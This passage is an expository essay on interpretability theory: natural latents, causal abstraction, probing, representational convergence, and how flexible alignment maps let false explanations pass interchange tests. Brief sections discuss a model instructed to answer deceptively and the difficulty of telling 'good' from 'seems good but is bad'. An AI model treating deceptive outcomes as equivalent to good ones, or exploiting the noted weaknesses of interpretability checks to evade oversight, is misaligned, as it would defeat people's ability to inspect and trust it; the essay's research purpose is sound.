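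The next system contains a bit that it doesn't use. Its inputs are $X_1 = (S, p)$ and $X_2 = (S, q)$, where $S$, $p$ and $q$ are independent fair bits, and its output is $p \text{ XOR } q$. The inputs are the two-bit strings from the section on natural latents, which share their first bit, so $S$ is an exact natural latent over them. But swapping both copies of $S$ never changes the output. A causal model in which the output equals $S$ scores 50%, the chance level, and any other model that gives $S$ an effect on the output also fails on some swap.

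Suppose the inputs are the same, but the output is now 1 only when both copies of $S$ are 1. The copies always match on ordinary inputs, so the output equals $S$, and swapping both copies changes the output exactly as the causal model predicts. This time $S$ passes in both frameworks.

| System | Variable | Uncertainty left after seeing one input | Dependence between inputs given the variable | Interchange accuracy |
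|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | $V$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Unused bit | $S$ | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Used bit | $S$ | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The system that uses the bit and the one that doesn't have the same inputs with the same probabilities, so they must have the same natural latent over those inputs. We can tell them apart by treating the output as a third observable, because $p \text{ XOR } q$ gives no information about $S$. But this fails if both systems also receive a bit $R$ that equals $S$ on every ordinary input, and the system with the unused bit outputs $R$ instead of $p \text{ XOR } q$. All the variables, including the output, then have the same joint distribution in both systems, so no choice of observables can separate them. Swapping the copies of $S$ while leaving $R$ unchanged does separate them.

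The central formal difference between the frameworks is that we can find natural latents from a single joint distribution, but we need the results of interventions to test a causal abstraction. A joint distribution supplies those results only under extra assumptions.

### What counts as an observable

The staircase variable $V$ can still be a natural latent over other parts of the system. Suppose the circuit has two battery-powered indicators, each of which lights when the circuit is closed. We can learn $V$ from either indicator, and once we know $V$, neither gives us more information about the other, so $V$ is an exact natural latent over the indicators. If they ran on the mains instead, the natural latent would be $V \text{ AND } c$. $V$ is also a natural latent over two later units of a network if each holds a copy of it. So the theory rules out $V$ as a natural latent over the switches,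 but not as a concept.

The latent is much less useful when the observables are whole layers of a language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost all settings of a standard model's weights, no two prompts produce the same final state at the last token. The full set of states in any layer therefore determines the prompt. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but they also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with matching states.

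The entire prompt is therefore an exact natural latent over any two layers. Each layer determines the prompt, and the prompt determines both layers, so the layers are trivially independent given the prompt. Any other natural latent over them contains the same information as the prompt. The prompt is useless as an abstraction because it leaves nothing out. To find something like $V$, a researcher would have to choose smaller parts that retain little of the input, which brings back the problem of choosing the parts.

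### Readable but unused

Real networks also contain information they don't use, like the unused bit. Researchers often look for information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing activations with swapping them between images in a model trained to count shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a single patch that contained a shape, but swapping these patches had no effect on the model's answer. This is expected at the end of the network, because such models read their answer from a separate summary token. Probes could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers.

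The opposite also happened in the middle layers. Probes recovered little about the count from the patches with shapes, but swapping one such patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one shape could change the answer from 1 to 2. A probe that finds nothing may be too weak to decode information the network uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B, a language model that they instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features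 that ranked highly only by probe weight flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Still, the features that best reveal a property to an observer are not always the ones that drive the output.

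A system may even contain the right answer without using it. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on its final layer could still recover the correct value 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

### Information that nobody can decode

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard something is to decode. Jenner, Lang and Chan illustrate this with a *one-way permutation*, a reversible scrambling $f$ that is easy to carry out but, as far as cryptographers know, practically impossible to undo. A message $X$ and its scrambled version $f(X)$ determine each other, so their mutual information is as high as possible, but someone who has only $f(X)$ can't in practice recover $X$.

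The translatability theorem has this problem. Suppose two observables each contain the same random string of 128 bits. Alice takes the string itself as her latent and Bob takes the scrambled version. Both latents are natural, so by the theorem Alice's is a function of Bob's. Alice can compute Bob's latent from hers in an instant by applying $f$, but computing hers from his requires inverting $f$. If the best method is to try every string, a machine that tries a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to get through them all.

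The theorem remains true, and Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents make translation possible in principle. But Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that when people say two minds share a concept, they usually also mean that the concepts are recognisably the same and fairly easy to translate. Much of the hope that shared concepts would make alignment easier depends on this.

Language models provide a milder real case. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the final state at the last token determines the whole prompt, but they leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from that state alone. Recovery is easy with the states at every position. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one can find the first token by trying the whole vocabulary, then the second, and so on. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million tries, while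 there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. The last state contains the whole prompt in both tasks, so entropy alone doesn't show which one is easy.

One possible repair is to count only the information that a decoder of limited power can extract. Processing a signal could then add information about its source, which is impossible under the ordinary definition. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with vision in *Use and usability*. The signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of an object, but a simple decoder can extract it only after the brain has processed them further. Proofs that rely on the ordinary rules of information theory would need to be rechecked, and Jenner, Lang and Chan expect that adapting the theory could take significant work.

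Interchange interventions avoid part of this difficulty because the network's own later layers do the decoding. Suppose the staircase network encrypts $V$ together with some random bits, and its later layers have the key. No probe could read $V$ from the encrypted block, but swapping the whole block would still change the output as the causal model predicts. If the later layers had no key, the swap would never have the predicted effect. Baker and colleagues similarly say that an encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to use it.

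### What makes an internal state a representation

Almost anything carries information about something. Heart rate carries information about excitement, but few people would say it represents excitement the way a thought does. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

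The unused bit fails Harding's use criterion. The site that holds $V$ meets the first two criteria, even though neither switch alone gives any information about $V$, because Harding requires only that the site itself carry the information. Redundancy requires every observable to carry it.

Harding tests whether a system uses information by removing it and checking whether performance gets worse, while leaving information about other properties as intact as possible. The test for error checks whether correcting the information improves performance. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing that state so that probes classify the word as a noun improves the judgement, the state was misrepresenting the word.

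Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to explain where the content of such states comes from. Suppose the last two inputs of their equality circuit stand for facial expressions. The variable $B_2$ then represents "these two faces have the same expression" because its value depends on the two faces in the right way and the final answer depends on its value. If both faces are smiling and we set $B_2$ to 0, $B_2$ is wrong and makes the answer wrong too. When a network implements the circuit, whichever part of the network corresponds to $B_2$ inherits this content.

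Error is harder to explain when nobody has intervened. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that accounts based on mutual information cannot count any response as an error. For example, people sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. A brain area that responded identically to faces and sockets would carry accurate information about whether something is "a face or a socket". We need some reason to say that its function is to detect faces before we can call its response to a socket a mistake.

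Causal abstraction has a version of the same problem. Suppose a network follows the equality circuit except on one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but a second circuit that includes the exception would match the network perfectly, and under that circuit the network has made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation depends on sometimes preferring a less accurate abstraction, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct departures from it.

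*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the error criterion. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims about what a model represents less general. For example, under a task-tied definition, the unused bit would begin to count as a representation if we retrained the system to output $S$, even though it would be the same bit in the same place.

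Whether a system uses a variable also depends on which manipulations we allow. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's alternative circuit, the variable that replaces $B_2$ already holds the final answer, so setting $B_1$ changes nothing and $B_1$ looks like an unused bit. We can still reproduce the effect that setting $B_1$ has in the original circuit if we also rewrite the replacement variable's rule so that it depends only on the last two inputs. If this combined operation counts as a single intervention, the alternative circuit implements the original. Causal abstraction therefore depends on the choice of manipulations much as natural latents depend on the choice of observables.

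Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this broad notion of implementation but don't think every implementation provides a good explanation. Usually we want to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. A child who uses the equality circuit to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces should also manage pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. This prediction is reasonable only if the child's own way of processing arrows feeds into the state that corresponds to $B_2$. We have no reason to expect this of a state that an outsider has assembled through complicated manipulations. Linear maps may do better. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables found with such maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish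 lira.

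## Which framework explains why different minds share concepts

A theory of shared concepts has to explain why minds that learned separately end up with the same variables, and how each can find the other's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that an AI meant to pursue human goals must build its own goals out of its versions of human concepts, not just record which concepts people use.

Jenner, Lang and Chan separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. They also note that the first claim requires the useful concepts to be few and distinct. One mind might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally useful, the candidate concepts would form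 a continuous range, and two minds would be unlikely to choose the same one.

### Why a learner might end up with a natural latent

The translatability theorem applies to agents who already have their latents, so it doesn't explain how they acquired them. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments to address this question, one from limited bandwidth and one from robustness.

The bandwidth argument concerns a system that predicts one observable from another but can't pass everything it receives from one stage to the next. Suppose the observables are the two-bit strings $X_1 = (S, p)$ and $X_2 = (S, q)$, which share their first bit, and the system can store only one bit about $X_1$ to predict $X_2$. Storing $S$ keeps everything relevant to $X_2$, but a system that stores $p$ or $S \text{ XOR } p$ can predict $X_2$ no better than chance. In general, a summary of $X_1$ that keeps everything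 relevant to $X_2$ is a mediator. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with just enough capacity for it has to store exactly that latent.

The argument works only if there is a natural latent. In the earlier example, two thermometers give noisy readings of the same gas. A system that predicts the right-hand reading from the left-hand one has to store the left-hand reading, and a system that predicts in the other direction has to store the right-hand one. These stored values differ 18% of the time. If there were a natural latent, both systems would arrive at the same variable.

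The robustness argument concerns a system that must still work when it loses some of its inputs. If it must give the same answer from either string alone, the answer can depend only on $S$. This requirement limits what the system can use, and lossless prediction sets the minimum it must store. A system that had to meet both requirements would keep only the natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell present both arguments as intuitions and say that this question was not the main focus of their paper. It is unclear how strong the pressures are in real networks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that nearly all language models of the standard design preserve the whole prompt in every layer, so strictly speaking, their layers are not narrow channels. Limited numerical precision, or the difficulty of using finely encoded information, might make the channel narrower in practice, but that would need its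 own argument.

### The theorem's premises in real minds

The first premise is that both agents assign the same probabilities to the two observables in question. They can disagree about everything else, but their agreement on these two has to be exact. Wentworth's post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes the problem with approximate agreement, which also arose with the two disks, where a one-in-a-thousand doubt was enough to block the translation.

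Neural networks have a similar problem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, a small Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar internal representations. Two models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also finds dissimilar representations in image classifiers that perform about equally well. As a partial fix, it proposes a different measure of distance between distributions and proves that models close by that measure must have similar representations, up to an invertible linear map. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

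This suggests the theory of natural latents may need a better definition of approximate agreement. Wentworth says a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs does not have this problem. A commenter on his work argued that the fragility may be correct, because a small amount of evidence can rightly change which concepts a person needs. In the disk example, about 10 bits of evidence would be enough to make Bob take noise as seriously as a copy.

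The lack of a proof that approximate agreement is enough matters most for AI systems that predict better than people do. The guarantee does not cover even a very capable AI that is only slightly better than humans at predicting some part of the world. If approximate agreement were enough, such an AI would need concepts for that part of the world that translate into human ones.

The second premise is that the agents divide their input into the same two observables. People see and hear, while a language model receives text. To compare such minds, someone has to pair their observations, for example by matching photographs with captions or sentences with translations. The experiments below all depend on such matching, usually done by a person who already has the relevant concepts.

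The third premise is that both latents mediate. Translating Bob's latent into Alice's requires only that Alice's is redundant and Bob's mediates, so a human concept could be translated from an AI's internal state even if the concept explained only a little of what the observables have in common. Mediation is easier to achieve because the AI's state can be as large as we like. Redundancy is harder for many human concepts to satisfy. For example, we may not be able to tell for certain whether a friend is sincere from any one conversation, or even from several.

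A large mediator also means that the two minds share a concept only in a weaker sense. Suppose Alice's latent is $S$, and Bob stores two bits, $p$ and $S \text{ XOR } p$. Together they determine $X_1$, so they mediate, and Alice can recover $S$ by combining them. But neither bit alone gives any information about $S$. The theorem's guarantee holds even though Bob has no separate variable for Alice's concept.

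If Bob's latent is also natural, it contains only the information in $S$, and this problem disappears. But the theorem still gives no reason to think that training will lead Bob to such a latent or, as the one-way permutation showed, that Alice could compute the translation.

### "Good" and "seems good"

A natural latent is defined only by the information it carries, which is a problem for alignment. A commenter on the natural latents project pointed out that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is probably one too.

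Suppose that every outcome is good, deceptive (it seems good but is bad) or plainly bad, and that we can tell which from either of two observables. If the observables have nothing else in common, this three-way distinction is a natural latent. The concept "good" covers only the good outcomes, while "seems good" also covers the deceptive ones. Both concepts are redundant functions of the natural latent, so the theorem guarantees a translation for each but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

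A researcher who wants to find "good" inside an AI therefore has to rule out other ways of grouping the same information. Human judgements may not help, because if people approve of every outcome that seems good but isn't, their approval matches "seems good" perfectly and "good" only imperfectly.

A related complaint is that the world contains far too many natural latents for the theory to pick out the ones that matter. The natural latents researchers have replied that some are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. What cats have in common can be learned from cats all over the planet, while one cat's genome can be learned only from that cat's cells. They argue that concepts covering more of the world are more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent has a special reason to care about something local. The critic replied that what cats have in common may not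 be what matters most about them, for example to a mouse, which needs to avoid the cat every time.

The size argument helps explain why people have a word for cats but none for most individual genomes. It helps much less with "good" and "seems good". People express approval whenever they evaluate something, so "seems good" may be just as widespread as "good", and it may be easier to learn from data made of human judgements.

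The same commenter guessed that training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements works to the extent that the strong model represents "good" with larger activations than "seems good". Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation that feeds into it, so larger activations would have more influence on what the model learns. The outcome would then depend on how a particular network encodes the two concepts, which the theory of natural latents does not specify.

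Interventions could in principle distinguish the two hypotheses. A researcher could swap the contents of a candidate site between a good outcome and a deceptive one, then check whether the model's later choices follow the true value or the apparent one. Swaps between good and plainly bad outcomes wouldn't help, because both hypotheses predict the same choices in those cases. The researcher therefore needs examples known to be deceptive.

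### Testing whether two networks share a variable

Causal abstraction includes no claim about whether different minds converge on the same concepts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes causal abstraction's methods as "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Finding the same algorithm in two networks shows that both fit the researcher's proposal, but does not explain why a third network would fit it too.

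The methods can, however, test whether one network can use another's variable. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends distributed alignment search to two or more networks. Each network gets its own rotation. The researcher runs network 1 on a base input $u$ and network 2 on a source input $v$, rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from network 2 into network 1, and rotates back:

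$$h_1' = Q_1^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_1 h_1(u) + D\,Q_2 h_2(v)\big]$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the rotations, which may also rescale the activations, and $D$ selects the coordinates to copy. If the networks have different widths, each needs its own version of $D$. The method learns the rotations from swaps in both directions and within each network, and Grant reports the accuracy in the worst direction. In the simplest version, the researcher doesn't have to say what the shared variable is, because the goal is for network 1 to continue as network 2 would have.

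The requirement to work in both directions matters because an older method, *model stitching*, can overstate how similar two networks are. Stitching learns a one-way map from one network's activations to another's. The map can draw on information that the first network doesn't use, and it needs only one working state for each output. Other researchers have successfully stitched networks trained on quite different tasks. In one of Grant's comparisons, stitching worked almost perfectly through only two dimensions, while the two-way method needed about four.

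Grant mostly studied small networks that count. In the main task, a network sees between 1 and 20 objects and then produces the same number of responses. Recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a memory, could exchange their states successfully when they differed only in their random starting weights. Exchanges between recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network used in most language models, had low accuracy, although their states scored as similar on two standard measures. The likely reason is that a transformer can look back at the whole sequence and recount at every step, so replacing its current state doesn't replace the count. The two kinds of network have the same information and behave the same way, but they use the information differently.

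Grant also compared recurrent networks that had to report the number of objects, the remainder after dividing it by four, or the number rounded to a multiple of three. Distributed alignment search found a single number variable in each network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less successful. Grant concludes that the encoding of number depends on the task. The theory of natural latents allows any function as a translation between networks, while this causal abstraction test allows only a rotation and a change of scale. If one network encoded a number as a length and another as an angle, the swaps would fail even though each encoding could be computed exactly from the other.

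In a first test of the method on language models, Grant trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights to produce either toxic or non-toxic text. Swapping states worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a non-toxic one. But it did not work significantly better between two non-toxic models than between mixed pairs, so the test is not yet a reliable way to recognise a safe model.

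Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, provide stronger evidence of convergence. Each of their language models learned a single language from separate text, and the non-English models' training data contained at most 0.1% English. They used several thousand translated sentences to fit a rotation that maps the English model's states onto another model's. On new sentences, the rotated state was closest to that of the correct translation 89% of the time on average across language pairs, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

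They then used the same rotation to transfer facts. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is", rotated its state at the word "France", and inserted the result into a German model at the name of a different country. This raised the German model's probability for the French capital in 85% of cases. Across five languages the rate was between 66% and 85%, compared with 76% to 98% for transfers within a single model and about 50% for random states. The measure is lenient because an answer can become more probable without becoming the model's first choice. They also chose the starting layer for each language according to how well the transfer worked.

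Even so, the rotation was not fitted to the factual task, to that position in the sentence or to the answers, so it would be unlikely to carry facts between models that had learned unrelated encodings. The result also shows that the translation is simple enough for researchers to find, which the translatability theorem does not show. But Zhou and colleagues did not test mediation or redundancy, so it is unclear whether the models agree because the shared variables are natural latents.

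### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as part of their evidence that convergence is common.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the main experiment of Huh and colleagues, which used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image and its caption, Huh and colleagues found the ten images that a vision model places nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. One pair of models scored 0.135, or about 1.4 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1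 matches out of ten expected by chance. More capable language models scored higher.

When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, the score fell to 0.008, or less than one match for every ten images. With so many candidates, a vision model can pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, and these sensible choices don't match. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the items, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the dataset grew. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

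Longer captions increased agreement between language and vision models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. The link between agreement and language models' capability also weakened. Recent language models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly held on two simpler language tests.

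In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found another problem. Wider and deeper networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. After the correction, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are neighbours. They call this weaker form of convergence the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*. Koepke and colleagues respond that ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is still a coarse test, so the remaining agreement is mostly about broad categories.

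The dispute is still open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove global convergence because of how it handles the best score across many pairs of layers. They also attribute the fall in neighbour overlap at least partly to dataset size, since ten neighbours cover shorter distances in a larger dataset. That makes the test stricter, but it doesn't explain why models of the same kind still pass it so much more often.

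The disagreement is partly about what should count as convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items converge locally and globally, while exact distances converge much less. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that the link between similarity and performance appears only in the nearest-neighbour measure.

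Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem with network size. Their measure of similarity between languages rose when the training text grew from 5 to 10 megabytes, and again when it grew from 100 to 1,000 megabytes, with network size unchanged in each case. Shuffled sentences scored far lower.

None of this directly tests natural latents. Two models can contain the same information but have different distances between their representations, so a low similarity score doesn't rule out translation. The split between broad and fine agreement is roughly what we would expect from redundancy, since an ordinary caption and its photograph both show that there is a car, but only the photograph shows its exact pose. By the same reasoning, longer captions should have produced more shared structure, but they did so only up to a point. The problem for causal abstraction is that similarity scores don't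 show whether a network uses the structure they detect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that the apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger hypothesis would have to consider what representations do in a task.

### A shared world or shared data

Current models may resemble each other simply because they learn from the same human culture. Their data is mostly photographs, text and code that people chose to produce, and it describes the world at the scales people care about. Many networks also have similar designs. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories.

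This is an objection to the broader hope that any capable mind in our universe would develop concepts like ours, but not to the translatability theorem, because shared data is one way for two agents to reach the same predictions. Someone who holds that hope can reply that models would converge further if they learned from satellite images, medical scans and every other kind of data, but people also built the instruments that collect such data and decided where to point them.

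Shared data doesn't guarantee shared representations either. Jenner, Lang and Chan cite a 2023 study of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and were trained on the same examples in the same order. The theory of natural latents doesn't predict that the representations would match, because if the two elements are chosen independently, like the positions of the two switches on the staircase, the only natural latent over them is a constant.

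Scientific models offer a partial test of the cultural explanation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take text strings as input, and others take the 3D positions of atoms. Their representations were significantly aligned, and better models had more similar representations. Captions and photographs can't explain most of that similarity, but culture could still contribute because scientists chose which substances to study and how to describe them.

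For a sharper test, a researcher could train networks on different observations of one simulated world, where it is possible to calculate in advance which variables are natural latents. If the networks could exchange those variables more successfully than equally useful variables that are not natural latents, the result would support the natural latents explanation of convergence, rather than only showing that convergence occurs.

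## Whether false explanations can pass causal abstraction tests

Researchers can use interchange interventions to distinguish variables that a network uses from those it merely contains, which they cannot do from a joint distribution alone. But they swap a high-level variable only indirectly, by swapping the activations that an alignment map matches to it. Distributed alignment search chooses the map that scores best on the test, so if the map is flexible enough, a high score may depend more on the map than on the network.

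### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove an extreme version of this. They let the alignment map be any invertible function of a layer's activations. As in distributed alignment search, the map turns the activations into new coordinates, and each high-level variable gets coordinates of its own. Some such map makes any algorithm match any network on every possible interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

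1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable needs a neuron, in an order that fits the order of the computation, and each layer needs a neuron to spare.
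5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that language models preserve the whole prompt supports the second. The third could fail for a model with a very large vocabulary, though in practice models seem able to produce every token. The fifth ensures that the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. The theorem rules out using the test, with no limit on the map, to find out which of several correct methods the network follows.

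The proof relies on the difference between the states a network actually enters and the far larger set of states it could be in. For example, suppose one layer in a version of the three-digit adding network has three units, which hold $a + b$, $c$ and $a$. Later layers add the first two units and ignore the third. The false hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = b + c$ and then adds $a$.

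We give every input a code number, so that (1, 2, 3) is 123 and (4, 5, 7) is 457. The map sends each input's activations to three coordinates that all equal its code, and assigns the first coordinate to $S$. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (457, 123, 123). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it represents. We use the codes to identify both inputs and calculate the output the hypothesis predicts, which is $1 + 5 + 7 = 13$. We then choose activations that no input produces and whose first two units add up to 13, such as 12.5, 0.5 and 0. Each of the 999,000 mixed combinations needs its own unused state, and there are enough because activations are real numbers.

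The false hypothesis now has an accuracy of 100%. The network contributes little to this result, because all it does is output 13 when it is put in a state that produces 13. The map finds $b + c$ and adds $a$, but it could follow any other procedure for adding three digits. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Countably many inputs can use only countably many states, which leaves uncountably many that the map can assign freely.

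### Perfect scores for untrained networks

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated invertible functions, and compared them with the usual rotations.

The first experiments used the equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original experiments. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the drop that had seemed to show where the network stores the two comparisons. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, where chance is about 50%. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for one hypothesis, that the network simply copies the first object forward. Further experiments suggested that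 the maps were too small for this hypothesis, since the activations did seem to contain the first object.

The second task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names, and it uses this variable to choose the name that completes the sentence. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with every model, and the match was perfect at every size before training. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

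The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Their perfect scores are possible because the test uses pairs of different inputs. If an input is paired with itself, swapping coordinates changes nothing, so any invertible map returns the original activations and an untrained model gives its usual wrong answer. Checking the models' ordinary accuracy would therefore have exposed these alignments. It wouldn't expose a false explanation of a network that solves the task by a different method from the one proposed.

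### The choice between linear maps and no limit

Restricting the map to rotations, or to linear maps more generally, prevents this kind of lookup. A linear map cannot apply a separate rule to mixed states, because its effect on ordinary states largely determines its effect on their mixtures.

Restricting the search to linear maps also means assuming the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks encode concepts along directions or in flat subspaces of their activations. If a network encodes a variable in some other way, a linear search will miss it and the researcher will reject a true hypothesis. But without the restriction, the researcher may accept a false one. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. The theory of causal abstraction has no rule for how complicated a map may be.

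Researchers disagree about how often the linear assumption fails. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in layers that no linear map can separate, with the size of each symbol's contribution encoding its position. But they know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that researchers have shown to be non-linear. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction encodes the day, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and swapping the values in that whole plane can then change the day.

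Researchers had a similar argument about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a property for itself from activations that barely encode it, so some researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity. Researchers never agreed on a limit to probe complexity, and Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty with alignment maps.

Sutter and colleagues' own results suggest that comparing a trained network with an untrained copy is a partial answer. The eight-layer map scores about the same on both, so its score doesn't show what the model learned. Simpler maps also began to work as training went on, and a linear map came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear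 maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may be doing some of the task itself.

Many researchers choose linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) say in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that they do so because a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence for an explanation. Their swaps are also projections, so they can compare the size of an edit with the natural differences between inputs.

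Linear maps can still support false hypotheses. In the adding network, we can replace the first unit with the coordinate $u = (a + b) + c - a$, which equals $b + c$, and leave the other two units unchanged. Swapping $u$ from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) sets it to 12. When we translate back, the first unit becomes $12 - 3 + 1 = 10$, and the network adds 3 and outputs 13, as the false hypothesis predicts. The swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs because the map reads $a$ from a unit that doesn't affect the network's output.

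### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can do something similar in real language models. It begins with a thought experiment about a competent model of English, which makes a verb agree with its subject in number and so continues "the man next to the counter" with "is". The subject's gender should make no difference. We add one neuron that is $-1$ for masculine subjects and $+1$ for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

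Suppose the model also has a direction that controls the verb, with $-0.5$ for singular subjects and $+0.5$ for plural ones. Writing the gender neuron first, "the man" is $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" is $(1, -0.5)$. An alignment map can now propose a single feature that lies at 45 degrees to both axes. If we swap this feature from "the woman" into "the man", half of the difference in gender stays in the gender neuron and an equal amount goes into number:

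$$(-1,\,-0.5) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\,0.5)$$

The model now outputs "are". According to the test, changing the subject's gender changed the verb's number, even though the gender neuron has no effect.

The general definition of a parasite feature uses two directions. Along a *discriminative direction*, every state whose input has some property lies above a threshold $d$, and every other state lies below $-d$. A *steering direction* controls the output, which is of one kind whenever the state is above a threshold $t$ along it and of the other kind whenever the state is below $-t$. An alignment map creates a *parasite feature* when it uses a discriminative direction to move states along a steering direction and the two are causally independent in the model. The paper does not define causal independence exactly, but it should usually hold if the directions concern unrelated properties of the data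 or if moving along one does not affect how the other controls the output.

A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, with any amount of amplification. Let $m$ be the distance the state moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. Swaps between the two classes must push the state past the steering threshold, and swaps within a class must not. A suitable map exists if some $m$ satisfies

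$$\frac{e + t}{2d} \;<\; m \;<\; \frac{g}{r}$$

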